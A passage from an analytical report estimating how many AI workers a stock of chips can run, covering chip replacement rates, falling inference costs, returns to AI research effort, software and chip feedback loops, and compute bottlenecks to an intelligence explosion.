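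The company therefore has 25% more AIs after one year and twice as many after four. If the first chips arrive a year after tape-out, the number doubles five years after engineers finish the design.

Newer designs will usually appear before the replacement is complete. The last column below assumes that each year's chip runs twice as many AIs per watt as the previous year's, which is much faster than recent progress at low speeds.

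| Years of replacement | AIs, with one new design | AIs, with a new design every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 |

By the fourth year, the newest chip runs 16 times as many AIs per watt as the original, but the fleet as a whole runs only 7.5 times as many. From then on, both figures double every year, so the fleet stays behind the newest chips.

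A company adopts new chip designs faster when its fleet is growing. If the company doubles its power supply in one year and fills all the added power with the new chips, it ends the year with three times as many AIs, compared with twice as many if it had added old chips. OpenAI's power capacity grew more than ninefold over 2024 and 2025, so at least 89% of it was less than two years old at the end of that period. The slow replacement in the example is therefore more relevant to a future in which power has become hard to add.

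### How far chips could improve

Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current kind of technology, and about a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit. It describes these numbers as very rough.

Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary circuits erase information all the time. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, the output doesn't reveal which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it.

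At its rated power and peak speed, the revised Jalapeño uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each 4-bit operation, enough to erase 18 million bits at Landauer's limit. A millionfold improvement would require computing hardware very different from today's, because each operation would have only enough energy to erase 18 bits, even if none were spent on moving data.

Present transistors would hit a limit much sooner. They need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, they leak current, and the wires between them take energy to charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates these losses for the standard type of transistor circuit and calculates a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. Jalapeño achieves 1.9 × 10¹³, which leaves room for about a 250-fold gain, reasonably close to Forethought's 100-fold.

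Both estimates could easily be wrong by several times in either direction. The number of AIs per watt could also stop rising well before arithmetic reaches its limit, because generating text requires moving a lot of data, and the energy used by memory and by the links between chips would have to fall too. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical AI chip that way. If each chip generation doubled the number of AIs per watt, as Rubin roughly does at low speeds, a 100-fold gain would take six or seven more generations.

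## How fast the cost of running an AI has fallen

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold a year. They cover different dates, tests and models, and nearly all track prices, which depend on more than the compute an AI uses.

### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Most studies pick a score on a benchmark and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Using this method, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At 9-fold a year, the price halves every 3.8 months, and at 900-fold it halves about every five weeks. A very high annual rate can come from one short drop. For example, a 30-fold fall in six months works out to 900-fold a year, even if the price then stops falling.

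These figures are prices per token between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so answers don't always get cheaper when tokens do. If the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens but an answer takes 5,000 tokens instead of 500, it still costs half a cent.

Other studies avoid this problem by measuring the cost of a whole task. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems on which models write code and improve it using feedback. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 on this test. Llama 3.3 70B later reached the same score for $0.0014, about 430 times less. Costs that halve every two months fall 64-fold in a year.

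In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running an AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, this figure refers to the cost of answering one question from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, using a model that gets at least 81.25% of the questions right. A model that answers multiple-choice questions cheaply may still be expensive to use for programming.

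Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

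| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Practice papers for AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

A value below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the 13 data points for software don't establish that costs fell. This is unfortunate because repairing software is much closer to the work AI workers do than answering science questions is.

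The rate also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more in capable models. If so, the fastest rates would apply soon after a new ability appears and wouldn't last.

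### The average model on sale

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price of a given capability across all models on sale, whereas tracking only the cheapest model leaves out most of the market. It uses 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores.

Suppose a model costs $4 per million tokens, and then a better one comes out at the same price. If the old model stays at $4, a price index that follows each model separately records no change, although buyers now get more for their money. Zhu's index captures the improvement by fitting

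log(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

Judging by the month effects, the price of constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, but the rise in capability was worth a fall of 0.58, which gives a net change of −0.51. Individual models' prices fell only 7% a year.

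The whole decline happened in 2025, mostly in months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also found signs that developers had trained models on questions from six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Without those six, the estimated fall is 1.4-fold a year, with an uncertainty interval that includes no fall.

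Averaging over the whole market only partly explains why Zhu's rate is so much lower than the others. In the same data, even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability threshold fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Zhu's period includes the months of 2026 when prices were flat. The thresholds were also low enough that several models already passed them at the start, so these figures miss the steep price drop that can follow a new ability's first appearance.

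Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but could not establish whether it rose or fell. Three versions of the calculation give a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120%, and a fall of 38%, and all three intervals include zero. The calculation depends on the number of tokens each model uses per task. Artificial Analysis measured this only in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Zhu reported a per-task result in an August version of the paper and withdrew it in November.

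This doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall in cost per question that Epoch AI found. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, which is too few to test that finding.

### From prices to compute

A provider's price for a task has three parts:

price = compute used × cost of each unit of compute × markup

Only the provider's cost, not the price it charges, determines how many AIs a given stock of chips can run. If a task costs a provider $1 and the provider charges $4, a new competitor could force the price down to $2, but the chips would run no more AIs than before.

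Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use open models to separate technical progress from shrinking markups. On mathematics, the price of all models fell 2.5 times as fast as the price of open ones, while on science it fell 1.2 times as fast. These estimates are imprecise, so the true effect of competition could be well outside this range.

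Prices can also fall more slowly than costs. Software improvements made Nvidia's GB200 rack roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive on DeepSeek R1 between 2025 and July 2026, but the posted prices of existing models barely changed. Providers may have kept the savings or passed them on as private discounts, which Zhu can't observe. They may also have had little reason to cut prices, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

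Cheaper chips account for another part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation drops 30% a year, so the same money buys 1.43 times as much computation each year (1 ÷ 0.7). Dividing the open-model results by 1.43 leaves a 3.2-fold fall per year for science and 3.3-fold for mathematics. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Using that figure instead gives about 3.1-fold for both.

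The best estimate is that software cut the cost about 3-fold a year, counting smaller models that do the same work, better serving software, and any reduction in the tokens needed. The 90% interval for science is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The estimate also depends on following only the best models. Across all open models, the cost of a given science score barely fell, and it rose slightly after correcting for cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers build many models for purposes other than a low cost on these tests.

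Part of the 3-fold gain required extra training compute, because developers train small models for longer or on the output of large ones. Another part may come from better chips, because the correction for chip improvements counts only arithmetic speed per dollar, and newer chips have also improved in other ways that matter for inference.

### An index that includes memory

Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure those improvements. The index compares AI hardware by memory, the links between chips, and FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

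The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent already has 262,000 tokens in its KV cache and each request adds about 1,000 more. With that many cached tokens, the result depends heavily on the chip's memory size and bandwidth. Chips that can calculate with shorter number formats also score higher. Epoch AI applied the index to all AI chips sold to date.

The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the first figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak arithmetic,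 Blackwell chips therefore have 2.7 times the agentic capacity of other chips.

The index describes what the hardware should be able to do and doesn't account for immature software. On Kimi K3, the GB300 fell short of its prediction by about half. If every type of chip falls short by the same proportion, the 4.6-fold growth still holds. If only Blackwell chips do, growth could be as low as 2.9-fold, because they make up 73% of the total and halving their contribution removes more than a third of it.

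Growth of this kind will probably slow. The index per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but Epoch AI's model predicts only a 2.2-fold rise from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because these additions are growing more slowly than total capacity, growth in the total has to slow too.

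Multiplying the 3-fold software gain by the growth in arithmetic gives about 8-fold a year. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different periods and very different workloads. Using the 4.6-fold growth instead would count some of the memory improvements twice, because they also lowered the prices used to derive the 3-fold figure.

### The 25-fold claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a much higher number in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the cost of inference falls 10-fold each year and the compute available for it grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AIs of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year. They argue that if this trend lasts until AIs do as much research as people, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

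Their direct evidence for the factor of 10 is one pair of prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By March 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. The price fell 8-fold a year if the drop took three years and about 15-fold a year if it took 2.3, so 10-fold is a reasonable summary of this drop. But the comparison covers only one level of ability, which was already far behind the best models by 2025. Prices per token also reflect any change in markups and the falling cost of chips.

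They give a second reason, based on "effective training compute", which combines the amount of hardware used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Hardware grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective training compute grows 13.5-fold, or "over 10x". They add that each doubling of effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. That would support the factor of 10, but most of the growth comes from using more hardware. With the amount of training hardware fixed, only the 3-fold gain from algorithms remains, and by the same rule the cost of running a model would fall 3-fold a year.

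That happens to match the software gain Gundlach and colleagues found from entirely different data, but the rule is uncertain. An earlier section used a square root to convert training efficiency to model size, which would turn a 3-fold gain into a 1.7-fold one.

The factor of 2.5 for compute looks about right or slightly low. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Compute used for inference could grow faster or slower than this if companies change the share they devote to it. With compute held fixed, however, this factor is 1, and the claimed increase falls from 25-fold to 10-fold before any other correction.

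Multiplying the two trends also double-counts cheaper hardware. Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips every year, its software stays the same, and new chips do twice as much for the money. The price of a token halves, and the company's budget buys twice as much compute. The company can run twice as many AIs on the new chips, but multiplying the fall in price by the growth in compute gives four times as many. Dividing the fall in price by the gain in chip performance per dollar corrects for this. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 for that gain reduces the factor of 10 to 6.7 and the total to 17.

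MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a possible 75-fold rate, which includes a further 3-fold a year that Anthropic informally estimated for improvements made after the main training. They note that many of these methods make better use of extra inference compute, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best. This improves an AI's results but takes up more of a chip, so counting the gain as extra AIs could easily overstate their number.

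### Slower rates

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the trends to slow. They assume that over a decade, training compute can grow another 10,000-fold before it meets limits such as electric power, and algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient. Together, these increase effective training compute 10 million-fold, or 5-fold a year. If inference costs keep falling as fast as effective training compute grows, and inference compute still grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of AIs grows 12.5-fold a year. On fixed compute, only the 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency counts, which is 2-fold a year.

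The table recalculates the growth in the number of AIs from each estimate. Where it removes the effect of cheaper chips from MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure or Zhu's, it uses Epoch AI's value of 1.49. For Gundlach and colleagues, it uses their own correction.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly growth on fixed compute | With 2.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10-fold | 25-fold |
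| The same, without cheaper chips | 6.7-fold | 17-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models on science, without cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 8-fold |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade, algorithms only | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Zhu's average prices, without cheaper chips | 1.1-fold | 2.8-fold |

Zhu's row is probably too low for this purpose, since posted prices can stay the same while providers' costs fall. The first row is too high because it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The row from Gundlach and colleagues is probably the best measure of software gains, though its 90% interval corresponds to a range of 4-fold to 17-fold in the last column.

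Over three years, a 3-fold annual improvement compounds to 27-fold, and a 10-fold annual improvement to 1,000-fold. The H100 in the first section's example ran 29 AIs with 50 billion active parameters. After three years at 3.2-fold a year, it would run about 950 AIs of the same ability, producing 33,000 tokens per second in total at 35 tokens per second each. If utilisation rose from 10% to 30%, reaching that total would also require shrinking the model 11-fold, to about 4.5 billion active parameters. That is demanding but plausible given recent progress in small models.

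After three years of 10-fold annual gains, the same chip would run 29,000 AIs and produce a million tokens per second. Even at 100% utilisation, that leaves a billion FLOP for each token, enough for a model with only 500 million active parameters. An AI that needed fewer tokens for the same work could use a somewhat larger model. Still, the output of a chip already in use is unlikely to grow this fast for three years, whatever happens to prices.

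All of these rates are for a constant level of ability, but developers rarely keep ability constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. On science questions, about half the apparent progress disappears when the cost is held fixed. A company that always used the newest model could therefore have run fewer AIs on the same chips each year.

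The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this burden may last. He argues that the reinforcement learning developers now use improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so the gains require more inference compute every time someone uses the model. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, and that Ord's estimates rest on little data. Both could be right, because a new ability may be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year or two later. In that case, the number of AIs would grow fastest on work that the best models learned to do some time ago.

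## Whether more AI workers make AI workers cheaper still

If AI researchers find a way to halve the compute an AI uses, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next saving. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small early example of AI reducing the compute that AI needs. But researchers tend to find the easy savings first, so later ones take more work. The loop speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each new saving takes.

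### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Effort here means the total so far. In an example from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, 200 people working for a year count as twice as much effort as 100 people working for a year. If r stays constant,

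efficiency = constant × (total effort)^r

To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Suppose AIs do all the research, and the company uses every gain to run more of them. It then has twice as many researchers for each new doubling, and

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

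If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but with twice the researchers it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and, even with twice the researchers, 1.35 times as long. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Small differences in r soon make a large difference to how long gains take. If the first doubling takes a year, a 32-fold gain (five doublings) takes four years when r is 1.2 and nearly ten when r is 0.7. A 1,000-fold gain takes about six years when r is 1.2 and 53 when r is 0.7.

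The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles their monthly output. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the threshold is still 1, but the pace changes more gradually. For example, if doubling the number of researchers raises their monthly output by only 41%, the factors of 0.89 and 1.35 become 0.94 and 1.16.

Taken literally, an r of 1.2 would also produce infinitely many doublings within about nine years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that this can't happen unless the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero, because researchers always need some time to build each improved system before it can help with the next. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to three months after about 12 doublings if r is 1.2, or after about three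 if r is 3.6. Growth could still be faster than exponential after that, but each round would take at least as long as training takes. Davidson and colleagues also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as the technology approaches its limits.

### Estimates for software

Researchers estimate r from past progress. If efficiency and effort both grew at steady rates,

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research effort)

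Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software. It found about 1.4 for training image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. It also estimated r for how efficiently more general software runs, and found 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best way to divide up limited resources) and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving programs.

The figure of 1.2 comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It covers new abilities as well as efficiency, treating each new ability as the efficiency gain that would have helped research as much. Including abilities raises the estimate, while allowing for limited experimental compute lowers it. The paper's range is 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress soon fades, and at 3.6 it takes 0.61 times as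 long. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) has a higher central estimate for language models, 1.89. Across the three fields they studied, some estimates are above 1 and others are below it. Ho and Whitfill stress that the data on both research effort and its results are poor.

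Most of these estimates concern training or general software, so they don't directly measure how quickly research makes AIs cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) comes closest. It starts from the 3.2-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to answer science questions, the estimate from open models' prices discussed earlier. Because that estimate comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training, for a pooled gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.36-fold a year, so r is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.36, or 1.07. Using only the estimate from open models' prices would give 1.36.

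| What became more efficient | r | Range | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.19 |
| Running language models, combined with training estimates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | 0.94 |
| AI software, including new abilities | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 |
| Training image classifiers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 |
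| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | not given | 0.61 |

Dividing by staff growth alone probably overstates r for a loop on fixed compute, because the companies' chip supply was also growing and researchers used many of the chips for experiments. If total research inputs grew 3-fold a year instead of 2.36-fold, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to 0.84.

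One of the three training estimates that Tadepalli uses is especially discouraging. By that estimate, training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. On its own, a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years would give an r of about 0.1. A company with fixed compute can't keep making its training runs larger, so it might lose most of this kind of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different methods.

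### The software loop and the chip loop

AI can also design better chips, which run more AIs to design the next ones. Past data suggest that each time cumulative inputs to hardware research doubled, the FLOP per second that a dollar buys doubled about five times, a 32-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues adjust this number of doublings, r, for AI researchers. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls from 5 to about 3. They double this to 6 because more compute also lets a company train more capable models, then reduce it to perhaps 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They lower it again, by an unspecified amount, because some experts think current chip technology is near its limits. These adjustments are rough judgements, but even large errors could leave r above 1.

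| | Software loop | Chip loop |
|---|---|---|
| Rough r | 1.2 | 4, before allowing for nearby limits |
| Delay in each round | Weeks for serving software, about three months for a new model | About a year or more from finished design to use |
| Forethought's chance that it speeds up by itself | 50% | 65% |
| Who would control it | Owners of AI models and chips, probably in the US first | Also chip designers, factories and equipment makers, including some in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |

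Forethought calls its probabilities very rough. They apply once AI does all the relevant research, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. With both loops running, the chance rises to about 75% because their r values add together. It isn't higher, in part because both loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, both will be weak if extra intelligence does little to speed up research.

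The chip loop is more likely than the software loop to speed up, but it is slower to start. In three years, a company could complete 12 three-month rounds of the software loop but only two 13-month rounds of the chip loop. Software work is also easier for AI companies to automate, because they can observe their own researchers' work and test results on a computer. Much chip expertise passes between specialists at other companies, and many hardware experiments take place in a laboratory.

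A limit on new chips would therefore stop the chip loop from adding AI workers, but the software loop would keep running on the chips already installed. Tadepalli argues that a government trying to prevent runaway progress should limit efficiency gains, and calculates that, at the central estimate, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would be enough. But the estimates range from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government couldn't know whether it needed to cut the returns by 6%, by more than half, or not at all.

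### Researchers need compute for experiments

The main objection to the software loop is that thinking is only part of research, since testing a new model design means training models. A company that runs 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips has 100 times as many ideas to test but no more compute to test them with. It may have less, since the researchers also use chips. Experiments already take most of companies' research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that they took 90% of that compute at OpenAI in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs.

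How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of thinking by people and AIs, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If σ is zero, more thinking is useless without more compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can raise research effort without limit.

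The table shows the effect of adding researchers while compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If σ is above 1, the condition for runaway growth is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually stop helping. Runaway growth then requires ideas to become so much easier to find as technology improves that even a fixed human staff could produce it. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

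They estimated σ using data from four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The more companies responded by using more compute per researcher, the higher the estimate of σ. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a major obstacle.

The second version counts how many experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its leading model. These experiments cost more as leading models grow, so cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make them cheaper. The estimate from this version was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

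Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most of them. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold and 0.89 is below it. A σ of 0.89 would still allow a lot of progress before the ceiling mattered, as the table shows.

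People who think the loop can continue reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can reject bad ideas before testing them, design tests that answer several questions, and learn more from small models. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over reliably to large ones, the same compute would support 1,000 times as many experiments. However, a one-time gain wouldn't remove the ceiling. To remove it, AIs would have to keep finding ways to predict how large models behave from ever smaller tests.

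Fixed compute also makes one part of the problem less severe than the historical data suggest. The largest experiments became more expensive from 2014 to 2024 because companies kept training larger models. If a company's chips are fixed, its largest training runs can't keep growing, so the number of full-size experiments it can run stays the same instead of falling.

The objection is also weaker for some of the work that makes AIs cheaper to run, such as writing kernels, because testing a kernel doesn't require training a model. But the gains from such work may run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some algorithms are already close to their limits, and that the steps AI doesn't improve come to account for most of the cost, as Amdahl's law implies. They expect AI research to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the easily tested improvements run out.

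Allowing for the lack of experimental compute lowers the estimate of r but does not rule out acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4 before this allowance, and Davidson and colleagues give it as 0.5 to 2 afterwards.

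### Research that AIs can't do yet

The formula for doubling times assumes that AIs do all the research. While people still have to do some of it, a larger number of cheaper AIs can speed up only the rest. Tadepalli calculates the most research a company could do if it had a fixed human staff and unlimited AIs:

ceiling = (1 − a)^(−2.56) × what the human staff could do alone

Here a is the share of research tasks that AIs can do. The exponent depends on how much extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another, and −2.56 is the central assumption. If tasks couldn't make up for each other at all, the exponent would be −1, which gives Amdahl's law. The ceiling is about six times what the staff could do alone if AIs can do half of the tasks, and about 360 times if they can do 90%.

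The acceleration therefore lasts only if AIs both become cheaper and take over new tasks quickly enough. A company that automates more tasks without raising efficiency spreads the same compute over more work.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AIs take over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI succeeds at half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long people took to complete METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. About half of the horizon's growth came from more training compute, so the estimate counts only the share that came from software. With these figures, doubling research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, compared with the twofold rise the loop needs. The corresponding return is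 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate is weakest in assuming that METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as real AI research.

When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

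The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes it too optimistic if the objection in the previous section is right. It could also be too pessimistic, because it doesn't fully capture what might happen if AIs became much better than people at choosing what to research.

### How strong the loop is now

The estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026 comes from an index the company published in September. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. The index was below 1% in February. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude had taken over.

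Anthropic also reported in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and at no cost, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law, or 2.2 times as fast in Tadepalli's model. The actual gain should be smaller than either, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

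Cunningham and colleagues, writing the same month, judged that the loops were not yet strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more compute or staff. They assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency once, and that each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort. Each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

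They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. In METR's survey of technical workers, the self-reported gain was only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would give 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

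The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year, as fast as research inputs, but they also cite a newer estimate of 10-fold for all algorithmic improvements. If the newer estimate is right, each doubling of research effort would produce about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their estimate of the actual gain. As in Tadepalli's model, the answer depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving.

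The loop also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the loop's strength, based on this kind of spending. By their figures, a one-point rise in capability is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this raises total research effort depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AIs. For total effort to reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half. No company has published its share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

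## How much work a larger number of AIs gets done

Ten AIs working on ten unrelated tasks can do ten times the work of one. On a shared project they get less done, because some of them wait, repeat each other's work or use tokens to coordinate. People may also have to check the results before anyone can use them.

### Working on the same project

Suppose a project would take one AI 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go to work that can't be split among AIs, such as choosing the overall design and fitting the finished parts together. By Amdahl's law, ten AIs need 10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19 hours, so they finish 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred AIs need 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast, and no number of AIs can finish in under 10 hours.

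An AI that has to wait wastes less than a person who does, because the chip can generate tokens for other sessions in the meantime. Tasks that can't be split among AIs therefore delay a project more than they reduce the total work a chip does.

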